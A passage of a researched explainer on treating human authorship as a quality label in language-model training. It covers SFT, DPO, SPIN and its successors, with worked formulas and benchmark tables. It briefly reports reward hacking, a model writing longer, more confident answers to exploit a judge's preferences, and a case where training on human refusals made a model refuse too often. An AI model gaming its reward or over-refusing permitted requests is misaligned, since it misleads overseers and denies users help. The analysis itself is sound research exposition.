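# Human authorship as a label for the quality of a response

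## What the rule is and where it enters training

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it which answers to give. To do this, the developer needs some way to mark answers as good or bad, but reading and comparing them takes a lot of time and money. Some developers instead treat an answer as good because a person wrote it, or as the worse of two because a model did. An *authorship label* is one that depends only on who or what wrote the text. A *judged label* comes from a person or a model that has compared the two answers.

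A person and a model might both be asked, "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" The person replies in two sentences that cold makes the starch in the loaf crystallise sooner, so it is better to keep bread in a bread bin or freeze it. The model gives the same reason at three times the length, adding that freezing nearly stops the process and toasting reverses some of it. Some readers would prefer the short answer and some the long one. A trainer who has read neither, and knows only that a person wrote the first, can judge the pair only by what is known about such writers and models in general. If the writer is a professional baker and the model often gets its chemistry wrong, that may be enough to favour the person's answer. If the writer was rushing through a hundred prompts for low pay and the model is one of the strongest of 2026, favouring the person's answer could easily be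 a mistake.

### How a model learns from answers

A language model takes in a text, the *prompt*, and produces a *response* one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call a model in training a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses, and they write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x.

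A *demonstration* is a response for the model to imitate, which developers usually present as the work of a person. The pattern that later work followed comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe hiring 40 contractors, whom they picked with a screening test, to write the answers they wanted the model to give. The resulting set covered about 13,000 training prompts. The next step was *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which adjusts the model so that the demonstrations become more probable. It does so by minimising

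$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here D is the collection of prompts x with their demonstrations y, 𝔼 is the average over that collection, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss is lowest when the policy gives each response as often as the writers do. The loss has no term for quality, so a clumsy demonstration counts as much as a good one.

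Training can also use comparisons. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked *chosen* (better) and the other *rejected* (worse). Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Models had written all the responses, so the contractors had to read them and could not rank them by whether a human wrote them. The "human" in "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the usual name for this procedure, refers to the people who rank the responses.

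Newer work has the same ambiguity. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares "human" with "synthetic" preference data by training models with SFT on the chosen responses and then on the pairs. For the synthetic data, one model wrote both candidate responses and a second model voted 32 times on which was better. For the human data, people provided the annotations. Both kinds of label come from judging responses, so the comparison does not test whether a person's answer is better than a model's.

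Rankings give only an order, and training by reinforcement needs a number. A *reward model* supplies one: it takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, r(x, y). To fit the scores to the rankings, trainers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

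The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B for prompt x. r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the rewards of the two responses. The logistic function σ turns their difference, z, into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is the base of natural logarithms. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of one point in A's favor gives 0.73, and a difference of three gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing, because the probability depends only on their difference. The trainer fits the reward model by maximizing the probability that the chosen responses in the data are preferred, then uses reinforcement learning to move the policy towards responses with high rewards.

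Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They start from the usual objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. For any policy that is optimal under that objective, the reward of a response equals a multiple of the log of how much more probable the response has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss of *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

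$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen response (w for "win") and y_l is the rejected one (l for "lose"). D is now the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over them. The policy being trained is π_θ, where θ is its parameters as before, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the model produced by SFT. The term h(y) is the logarithm of the ratio π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), so it measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of response y. The positive number β controls how far the policy may move from the reference, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is again the logistic function.

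A training step raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, and the update is strongest when the policy currently ranks y_l above y_w. The trainer decides which response is y_w, and the update is the same whether a careful reader picked that response or a script selected it because a person had written it.

### Four places where authorship stands in for quality

**Demonstrations as the target of SFT.** If people wrote the demonstrations and nobody graded them, the main reason to imitate them is that people wrote them, along with any screening the writers passed. The assumption that human authorship indicates quality is easy to overlook here because SFT involves no rejected answer. But the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so making the demonstrations more likely makes other responses less likely, which can include better answers the policy would have given on its own.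 This hardly matters if the model writes worse than its demonstrators, but a model that writes better than them would get worse by imitating them perfectly.

**Human answers marked "chosen".** The trainer pairs a person's answer with the model's own and marks the person's as better without comparing the two. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) are unusually open about this assumption in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. Their method, DITTO, has the model generate examples "presumed to be inferior to expert demonstrations". DITTO adapts a model to one user's writing from fewer than ten samples. Because the model can generate any number of inferior examples, a handful of emails can produce a large set of preference pairs. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language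 Models*, also ranks the human answer above the model's, but across whole SFT datasets. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) builds on SPIN.

Training on pairs of this kind resembles plain imitation. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO with a fixed set of chosen responses and fresh samples from the policy as the rejected ones approximates SFT on the chosen responses alone. The paper also varied the quality of each side separately and found that the chosen side matters far more. So the value of the pairs depends mostly on how good the human answers are, and marking the model's answers as worse adds less than one might expect.

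Even a correct label can train a model badly. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by developers at the video platform Bilibili to train their small chat model to refuse unsafe requests. They used human-written refusals as the chosen responses and the model's own responses as the rejected ones. When a request is unsafe, the human refusal is presumably the better response nearly every time. But the human refusals had high perplexity, which means the model gave their wording a very low probability, and training on them made the model refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. The team abandoned this method and prompted the model to write the refusals itself.

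**Human-likeness as a reward.** A *discriminator* is a classifier that learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's responses, and its score can serve as a reward for sounding like a person. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives that reward only when the answer also passes a correctness check. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge model's prediction of which of two responses a person wrote. That project aims to simulate human users, so resembling a person is the task, whereas for an assistant that answers questions about bread it would be a proxy for the quality of the response.

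**Human answers as references.** A judge can use a human-written answer as a reference when deciding which of two model responses is better. The human answer is not itself ranked against the model's. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judging with references on 11 open models. With references written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, the judges picked the same response as human annotators 79.1% of the time, against 73.7% with the team's own prompt and no reference. Judges as strong as GPT-4o also improved when they had good human-written references. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark that uses human-written responses in the same way, reports gains of up to 3.2% in agreement with human judges.

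These results are better evidence for using a good key than for using a human one. When Shi and colleagues later trained models with this method, they used references from another model, DeepSeek-V3. Whoever writes the key, it can also lead the judge to penalize additional content. In their main prompt, Shi and colleagues instruct the judge to discourage extraneous content that goes beyond the reference, and in a stricter variant they instruct it to pick the response more similar to the reference. With the baker's two sentences as the key, the remark about toasting could count against the longer answer. A reference solution in mathematics does not have this problem, because a checker can compare the final results and accept any route to the right one.

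### How often the label is right

For a prompt drawn at random from the training set, with one answer from the human writers and one from the model, let q be the probability that the human answer is truly better, counting a tie as half. An authorship label that always favours the person is right with probability q. This shortcut introduces few errors if q is 0.95, but it is no more accurate than a coin flip if q is 0.5.

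Nobody can observe q directly, but a *blinded comparison*, in which judges do not know who or what wrote each text, can estimate it. The *win rate* of the model is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer its answer, here with ties split evenly between the two sides. If the test measures quality, then

$$q = 1 - (\text{the model's win rate})$$

Suppose judges compare 200 pairs, prefer the model's answer in 110 and the person's in 70, and call 20 equal. Counting each tie as half a win, the model's win rate is (110 + 10) / 200, or 60%, so q is 0.4. A trainer who marked all 200 human answers as chosen would get the order wrong more often than right.

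The judges have to be blind to authorship because knowing the author can change their preference. In a multilingual study, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators mostly preferred human text when they could clearly recognise it, and otherwise tended to favour machine text. People can also prefer answers that sound less human. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged the AI's direct answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, yet preferred them in 60.4%. Annotators answered both questions on the same screen, so one answer may have influenced the other. If preference tracked quality there, these figures, taken at face value, would put q at about 0.4 for that collection, and a discriminator trained on it would reward the answers that people liked less.

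Shaikh and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that an expert's responses earn at least as much reward in expectation as any other policy's. This can be true even when most of the labels are wrong, since q is the share of pairs in which the person's answer is better, regardless of the margin. For example, the person's answer might be better by five points on four of ten prompts and worse by one point on the other six. The person then leads by 1.4 points on average, but q is only 0.4. A preference pair does not record the size of the difference, so the six slightly worse answers enter training simply labeled as better.

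*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) deals with noisy preference data by assuming that each label has been flipped with a fixed probability ε, which corresponds to 1 − q for authorship labels. The method corrects the loss for the expected flips, which involves dividing by 1 − 2ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this divisor reaches zero at ε = 0.5, where the labels are pure noise, and puts most real annotation noise between 0.05 and 0.2. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) observes that collecting more pairs does not help by itself, since the share of wrong labels stays the same.

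The parallel is imperfect because random flips can favour either answer, whereas every error in an authorship label favours the human-written one. At q = 0.5, authorship labels carry no net information about which answer is better, but DPO will still move the policy towards whatever distinguishes human writing.

The value of q for "humans against AI" also depends on the prompts, the writers, the model and what counts as better. When DITTO adapts a model to one user's emails, that user's taste is the standard, so a high q is plausible even against a very capable model. The bread question gives no such reason to expect a high q. Human authorship doesn't guarantee quality either. Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on one widely used source of human preference data were much worse than models trained on another, even after standard cleaning. Their finding concerns human judges,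 but it is a good reason to vet human writers too.

Researchers and developers hold three main views on what to do with the label. Some think a trainer should treat the human answer as better by default. Others think each answer should be judged on its merits, whoever wrote it. A third group would keep human authorship as one signal among several, alongside checks of correctness and judgments of quality.

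## The case for treating the human answer as the better one

If a model writes much worse than the people it learns from, a trainer can mark every human answer as better without reading any and be right nearly every time. If q, the probability that the label is right, is 0.95, then 5% of the labels are wrong, which is at the low end of the range given earlier for ordinary annotation noise. Paying readers to compare the same answers could easily produce worse labels.

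Labeling the human answer as the better one also takes little work. A developer who has done SFT already has the demonstrations, and the model can write the rejected answers itself. In their work on SPIN, Chen and colleagues generated answers to 50,000 prompts in about an hour and a half on a machine with eight GPUs. A person comparing that many pairs at one minute each would need more than 800 hours.

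Judges also have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit. If a reader tends to prefer long and confident answers, a model trained on that reader's choices will write longer and more confident answers, whether or not they are better. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. With an authorship label, the trainer rejects the model's answer however long or flattering it is, so the model can only do better by writing more like the demonstrations.

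Training on pairs has two advantages over SFT, which only imitates the demonstrations. First, SFT never shows the model its own mistakes, whereas the rejected answers in the pairs are a sample of what the model currently gets wrong. Second, pairs can still improve a model after more SFT stops helping. When Chen and colleagues gave a model another pass of SFT on data it had already learned from, its average score on a set of benchmarks fell from 58.14 to 57.23. They got a much higher score from the same data by using pairs.

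### How self-play fine-tuning works

SPIN starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, and it reuses the same prompts and demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes one answer to each prompt.
2. A script pairs that answer with the demonstration for the same prompt. It marks the demonstration as chosen and the model's answer as rejected.
3. The trainer adjusts the model to favour the chosen answers over the rejected ones.
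4. The adjusted model becomes the current model, and the next round begins with fresh answers from it.

The mathematics starts from a scoring function, which should give demonstrations higher scores than the model's answers. The next model should then produce answers that score highly, without moving too far from the current model, π_t. The positive number λ sets the penalty for moving away. As in the derivation of DPO, the model's own probabilities can stand in for the score. One model can therefore do the scoring and the writing, and the two problems collapse into a single loss:

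$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

Here y is the demonstration for prompt x, y′ is the current model's answer, and π_θ is the model in training. The function ℓ(z) equals −log σ(z), so this is the DPO loss with λ in place of β and the current model as the reference. SPIN differs from DPO in that the reference changes every round and nobody compares the answers. At the start of a round π_θ equals π_t, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69.

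Chen and colleagues illustrate SPIN with a question about the most popular form of transport for commuters in Southampton. The model first answered that 55% use cars, 23% public transport and 12% bikes, while 10% walk. In the demonstration, the writer says they have no access to current data, but that buses have historically been the most popular and the city also has good trains and taxis. SPIN treats the demonstration as the better answer. After one iteration, the model gave no percentages. It answered that it lacked the latest statistics and that public transport was the most popular form according to previous reports, and it also mentioned cycling, walking, cars and taxis.

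Chen and colleagues call the percentages potential hallucinations, which is plausible, but they do not check either answer against real commuting figures. The example shows that the model imitated the caution of the demonstration, but not that the new answer is more accurate.

Another example is easier to check. The prompt gives two addresses in Bonn and asks whether they are the same place. The model said yes before SPIN and after one round. After two rounds it said no, which matches the demonstration and is correct based on the text of the prompt. But the model did not always stay as cautious as it was in the Southampton answer. Asked about the economic growth of the town of Horsham, the model after three rounds cited a 2019 PwC report forecasting growth of 2.3% a year. The demonstration for that prompt gives no figures and refers the user to official statistics.

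### Where the training stops

Chen and colleagues prove two results about where this process leads. Theorem 5.2 assumes that some setting of the model's parameters would reproduce the distribution of the demonstrations, π_data, exactly. It has two halves:

- If the current model already matches π_data, no change to it can lower the loss, whatever the value of λ.
- If the current model does not match π_data, then for a suitable λ some other model has a lower loss, so training has somewhere to go.

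The first half follows from symmetry. When the model matches the data, the demonstration and the model's answer come from the same distribution, so any two answers are as likely to appear in one order as in the other. A change that lowers the loss on one ordering raises it at least as much on the other, because ℓ is convex. The second half follows from comparing the current model with one that reproduces the data. The latter has the lower loss if λ is small enough, and its advantage grows with the difference between the two distributions.

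As with supervised fine-tuning, the goal is to match the demonstrators, whatever the quality of their answers, so even a model that wrote better than the demonstrators would be trained to write more like them.

Theorem 5.4 describes a single round. If training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, and a model can represent the result, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

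The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". An answer becomes more probable if the demonstrators give it more often than the model does, and less probable if they give it less often. The exponent 1/λ sets the size of this change.

Suppose the Southampton question had only two possible answers, a cautious one and one with invented percentages. The demonstrators give the cautious answer 80% of the time and the model gives it 50% of the time. After one round, the model gives it 80% of the time with λ = 1, 67% with λ = 2 and 57% with λ = 5. With λ = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and the model's odds of giving the cautious answer rise from even to about a million to one, far beyond the demonstrators' four to one.

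That last case matters because Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for most of their training. They take Theorem 5.4 to confirm that the process converges to the data, but the formula gives convergence only when λ is above 0.5. Below that, each round would overshoot by more than the last if it were trained all the way to its minimum. Their experiment presumably avoided this because two passes over the pairs at a very low learning rate stop well short of the minimum. They were also more careful towards the end, cutting the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raising λ to 5 in the final one.

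### What the experiment found

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had fine-tuned it on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. The researchers drew 50,000 prompts from that set and ran SPIN for four rounds. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs, which brought the total to 100,000.

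They measured progress on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The table gives the average score and the scores on three of the tests: GSM8k (school mathematics problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects). The last column gives the MT-Bench score, which is GPT-4's rating of a model's conversation from 1 to 10.

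| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8k | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |

Most of the improvement came from mathematics and truthfulness, while the MMLU score fell by about a point. The average score rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and finally 0.19. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had reached a limit. Reaching it required fresh answers, because training for longer on the first round's pairs never matched the second round's results.

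The most impressive comparison is with training on judged labels. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used DPO to train a model of the same kind on pairs of answers scored by GPT-4. Chen and colleagues report a leaderboard average of 61.31 for a DPO model trained on about 62,000 such pairs, which SPIN passed in its second round without any judge. However, the judged labels did better in conversation. Tunstall and colleagues report an MT-Bench score of 7.34 for their model, while the best SPIN model scored 6.78. Their pairs contained answers from several other models, some of them much stronger, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

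Later reruns of SPIN by other teams have produced less favorable results. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that, on ten benchmarks, SPIN with 50,000 demonstrations raised the Zephyr model's average from 38.56 to 41.14 at best, while plain SFT on the full 200,000 raised it to 42.01. With Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr derives, SPIN started at 42.51 and ended at 42.32. SFT's gain also conflicts with the drop that Chen and colleagues saw when they trained for another pass. The benchmarks differ, but it seems unsafe to assume that more SFT won't improve a model before a trainer moves on to pairs.

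### The "human" answers came from a chatbot

Chen and colleagues call their demonstrations human-annotated throughout and describe SPIN as learning to tell human responses from a model's. But in describing their experiment, they report that OpenAI's Turbo APIs produced the UltraChat dialogues. The demonstration about Southampton begins "I don't have access to current data", a very common phrase in chatbot responses that would be odd coming from a person.

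In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million dialogues that they say involves no human queries. They had one copy of ChatGPT play the user and ask questions while another answered. ChatGPT also produced most of the opening questions, starting from lists of topics, types of writing and well-known real-world things. Human writing entered mainly through 10,000 web passages, which ChatGPT used as material for tasks such as summarising and rewriting. The team told the copy playing the user to imitate human behaviour, because otherwise it tended to act like an assistant. They also removed exchanges such as "Thank you" and "You're welcome" to make the users more realistic.

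Tunstall and colleagues then cut the collection down to about 200,000 dialogues. Their first model, trained on everything, had picked up some of ChatGPT's habits, such as prefacing answers with "I don't have personal experiences" even when asked how to clean a car. They filtered out many replies with such phrases and corrected the capitalisation. They call this training stage *distilled* SFT, meaning that a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger one, and they say their method needs no human annotation.

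The SPIN experiment shows the value of imitating a stronger model. Tunstall and colleagues name GPT-3.5-turbo as the source of UltraChat and list its MT-Bench score as 7.94. SPIN raised the Zephyr model's score from 5.94 to 6.78, closing a little over two fifths of the gap, though the version of GPT-3.5 that wrote the dialogues may differ from the one that was tested. This supports part of the case for the label, because always preferring the stronger writer did help the weaker one. It provides no evidence about people, because GPT-3.5 wrote the preferred responses, and the procedure would have been the same if they had been labelled that way.

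Even with a stronger writer behind the demonstrations, the label was often wrong. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, ran SPIN on a Zephyr model and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the model's answer and the demonstration for each prompt out of 100. In every round, the model's answer scored at least as high in about 30% of cases. Since a tie counts as half, q is 0.7 or somewhat more. That is well below the 0.95 of the favourable case, though the estimate relies on a single model as the judge.

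Some of the mistakes are easy to see. One prompt is a request for a thorough review of a recently bought item of clothing, and the demonstration is "I am incapable of purchasing clothes or reviewing them." The Zephyr model wrote a detailed review of a blouse, which is surely closer to what the user wanted. Another prompt is a request to paraphrase a sentence, and the demonstration only rewords the request. Yang and colleagues present both as cases in which a model surpasses human-annotated data, but both "human" answers are poor replies from ChatGPT.

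SPIN's best-known successors do not provide the missing evidence for a human label, because they also train on UltraChat200k, and their papers describe its answers as human or expert work. Methods such as DITTO, which learn from a person's own writing, would provide better evidence.

### The ceiling

The other difficulty would remain even if experts had written every demonstration. Theorem 5.2 guarantees that training can still change the model until it matches the data, but it also means that training won't push the model any further. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target generated by humans "inherently imposes a ceiling" on what the fine-tuned model can do. They suggest that reaching a superhuman level would require a target that changes during training.

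This objection is mild when the model is far below the ceiling, as Zephyr was, and a trainer can raise the ceiling by finding better demonstrators. But the objection gets stronger as models improve. By 2026, a trainer could struggle to find people who write better answers than the best models across a broad range of prompts.

SPIN also becomes less reliable as the model gets close to its target. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* and *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two papers by overlapping teams, attribute this to the loss containing only the difference between two scores. In the extreme case, where the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two logarithms cancel, the loss is log 2 whatever the parameters are, and the model learns nothing from the pair.

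Two answers from the same distribution will usually differ. By Theorem 5.2, the unchanged model is still the best one on average for such pairs. But each pair pushes the model towards one answer and away from another that is just as good, and with a limited number of pairs these pushes may not cancel out, so the model can drift.

A loss based on differences can also fall while the model becomes less likely to produce the demonstration, and this can happen long before the two distributions meet. Suppose λ is 1 and the log-probability of the demonstration falls by 2 during a round, while that of the model's answer falls by 5. The difference is now 3 in the demonstration's favour, so SPIN's loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05, yet the model is only about 14% as likely to produce the demonstration as before.

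Something like this happened in practice. Wang and colleagues found that the demonstrations' scores fell in SPIN's first round, and the gap widened only because the scores of the model's answers fell faster. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that in the second and third rounds the demonstrations became less probable than the answers the trainer had rejected.

### What the successors repair

SPACE replaces the comparison with two separate judgments. It treats training as a classification problem in which the model must recognise each answer as either a demonstration or its own work. With equal numbers of each, the loss is

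$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y)) + \log\sigma(-r(y'))\big], \qquad r(u)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(u\mid x)}{\pi_t(u\mid x)}$$

where u stands for either answer. The first term rewards the model for making the demonstration more probable and the second for making its own answer less probable. In the example above, this loss would rise from 1.39 to 2.13, because a fall in the demonstration's probability now counts against the model. If the two answers are identical, the loss is lowest when r is zero, so the pair tells the model to leave that answer's probability alone.

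The triplet method, T-SPIN, keeps the comparison and adds another one. Before training starts, the original model writes an answer y₀ to every prompt. The loss then ranks the demonstration above the current model's answer, and the current model's answer above y₀:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big) + w\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

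The number α scales the differences, and w is the weight of the added comparison, which the team set to zero in the first round and 0.1 afterwards. When the model's answers become hard to distinguish from the demonstrations, the comparison with y₀ can still guide training. The formula also drops the reference model π_t and uses the probabilities themselves, so a demonstration can no longer score well while being less probable than the rejected answer.

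The added comparison relies on another authorship label. It assumes that the current model's answer is better than the original model's because the current model has had more training, and nobody checks whether it is.

Both methods outperformed SPIN in their developers' tests, which ran for five rounds with 50,000 demonstrations. Each paper's scores are averages over ten benchmarks, but the two papers use different sets, so scores can be compared only within a row.

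| Test | Starting average | SPIN, best round | SPIN, last round | New method, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE on Zephyr (Wang and colleagues) | 44.88 | 48.25 | 47.26 | 49.00 |
| SPACE on Mistral-7B (Wang and colleagues) | 48.42 | 49.33 | 48.57 | 52.43 |
| T-SPIN on Zephyr (*Triplets Better Than Pairs*) | 38.56 | 41.14 | 40.62 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN on Mistral-7B (*Triplets Better Than Pairs*) | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.32 | 45.02 |

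In all four tests, SPIN's score peaked and then fell, whereas the new methods finished at their highest score. The gains were quite uneven across benchmarks. On the Zephyr model, T-SPIN gained 4.9 points overall, and about 4.3 of these came from two benchmarks, GSM8k and a test of following precise instructions.

These results also strengthen the argument that training on pairs improves a model more than SFT on the same demonstrations. With 50,000 demonstrations each, T-SPIN averaged 42.56 on the Zephyr model after two rounds and SFT averaged 40.65. With all 200,000 demonstrations, SFT averaged 42.01.

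Neither SPACE nor T-SPIN removes the limit that the demonstrations set on the model. Wang and colleagues prove that the SPACE loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrations, and that a model which has reached that point will stay there. SPACE is therefore a more dependable way to reach that match. T-SPIN ranks the demonstration above every other answer, so no answer from the model can count as better. Both papers assume a fixed target and leave changing targets to future work. A dependable match is what a trainer wants from a model that imitates one person's emails, but it holds back an assistant that could become better than its demonstrators.

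To get past the ceiling, training has to allow the model's answer to be chosen over the demonstration. Yang and colleagues therefore drop the authorship label. After an initial round of ordinary SPIN, they mark whichever answer GPT-4o-mini scores higher as chosen, and keep the demonstration if the scores tie. They also add trainable noise to the reference model to stop training from stalling. Their Zephyr model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.7 to 61.2, while in their SPIN runs the average peaked at 59.6 and fell back to about where it began.

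Each of the two changes improved on SPIN when tested separately. Relabelling helped most in the round where the model's answers beat the demonstrations most often, as one would expect if wrong labels were causing the problem. But relabelling also brings back the judge, whose weaknesses a model can exploit. GPT-4o-mini both chose the training labels and rated the finished models' answers, so the benchmark scores are better evidence than its ratings that relabelling helped.

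## The case for judging each answer whoever wrote it

Yang and colleagues let a judge overrule the authorship label. Many researchers would go further and drop the label. They see authorship as at best a guess about quality, and a trainer who can have the two texts compared doesn't need it. If the baker's answer about bread is better than the model's, it is because it is clearer or more accurate, and a reader can check for that directly.

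Suppose a judge picks the better answer with probability a, and the human answer is better with probability q. The judge's label is then more accurate than the authorship label whenever a is greater than q. Few judges would be that accurate at q = 0.95, but at q = 0.5 any judge who does better than chance is an improvement. Nobody can estimate q without comparing some of the answers, so even a trainer who relies on authorship needs to judge some of them to justify doing so.

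### How models came to beat the human answers

This view gained support as laboratories compared their models with the human answers they had been using as targets. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. The human answers were summaries that people had added to their own posts. To limit the effect of length, the team kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

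Some of the models learned only to imitate these summaries. The others, the feedback models, also learned from hired labellers' comparisons of pairs of summaries, through a reward model and reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred a large imitation model's summaries to the human ones in 43% of comparisons. They preferred the summaries of a feedback model a tenth of that size in 61%, and those of a feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters in about 70%, or about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. If these preferences measured quality, q was between 0.3 and 0.4 for the feedback models, so most authorship labels would have been wrong.

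The human summaries were fairly weak, though. Reddit users had written them for their own posts and had no reason to polish them. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators wrote new summaries of Reddit posts, and judges preferred these to the originals 72% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's rate against the originals was 70%, so the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the annotators would beat the model about 52% of the time. This is only a rough guide because the two projects had different judges, but it suggests that the model wrote about as well as careful annotators. The value of q depended heavily on which people wrote the summaries.

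OpenAI's next comparison used stronger human answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. Contractors used the same browser to produce about 6,000 demonstrations, and labellers made about 21,500 comparisons between model answers. The best system was trained to imitate the demonstrations. For each question, it wrote 64 answers and submitted the one that a reward model scored highest. With ties counted as half, labellers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. That puts q at 0.44 for the demonstrators and 0.31 for Reddit.

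Nakano and colleagues tried to blind the comparison with Reddit answers. Because those answers rarely cite sources, they removed the citations from the model's answers, and they hired new contractors who had not seen their detailed criteria. The model's style still differed from Reddit's, which could have revealed which answers were the model's. They put more weight on the comparison with the demonstrators, in which both sides cited sources and wrote in a similar style. But the labellers in that comparison followed the same procedure as those who had supplied the some 16,000 judgments used to train the reward model. The demonstrators had similar instructions, but the system also had the reward model to help it choose what to submit.

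The result also depended on the task. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common falsehoods, the system's answers were both true and informative 54% of the time, below human performance.

By 2023 such findings were changing how developers spent their annotation budgets. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how a team at Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540. The team had examined 180 examples, with human answers beside samples from its own fine-tuned model, and was surprised that the model's answers were often competitive. It moved its effort to comparisons and collected more than a million. A check of 180 examples by the model's own developers is weak evidence about q, but it convinced them that more handwritten answers were a poor use of money.

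### How judging can pass the limit of imitation

*Llama 2* gives two reasons for the change. A model that imitates annotators also learns from their careless answers, and its writing is limited by the ability of the best annotators. Judging answers does not impose the same limit, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. The paper compares this to art, which many people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists. Stiennon and colleagues likewise expected learning from comparisons to suit tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a lot of time.

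A simple calculation shows how a judge can improve on the demonstrators without anyone writing a better demonstration. Suppose a model imitates its demonstrators perfectly, so that its answers are as good as theirs and vary as much. The model writes two answers and a judge picks one. How often will the pick be better than a new answer from a demonstrator?

All three answers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The better of the model's two therefore beats the demonstrator's answer two times in three, and the worse of the two beats it one time in three. If the judge picks the better one with probability a, the chance that the pick wins is

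$$a\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + (1-a)\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \frac{1+a}{3}$$

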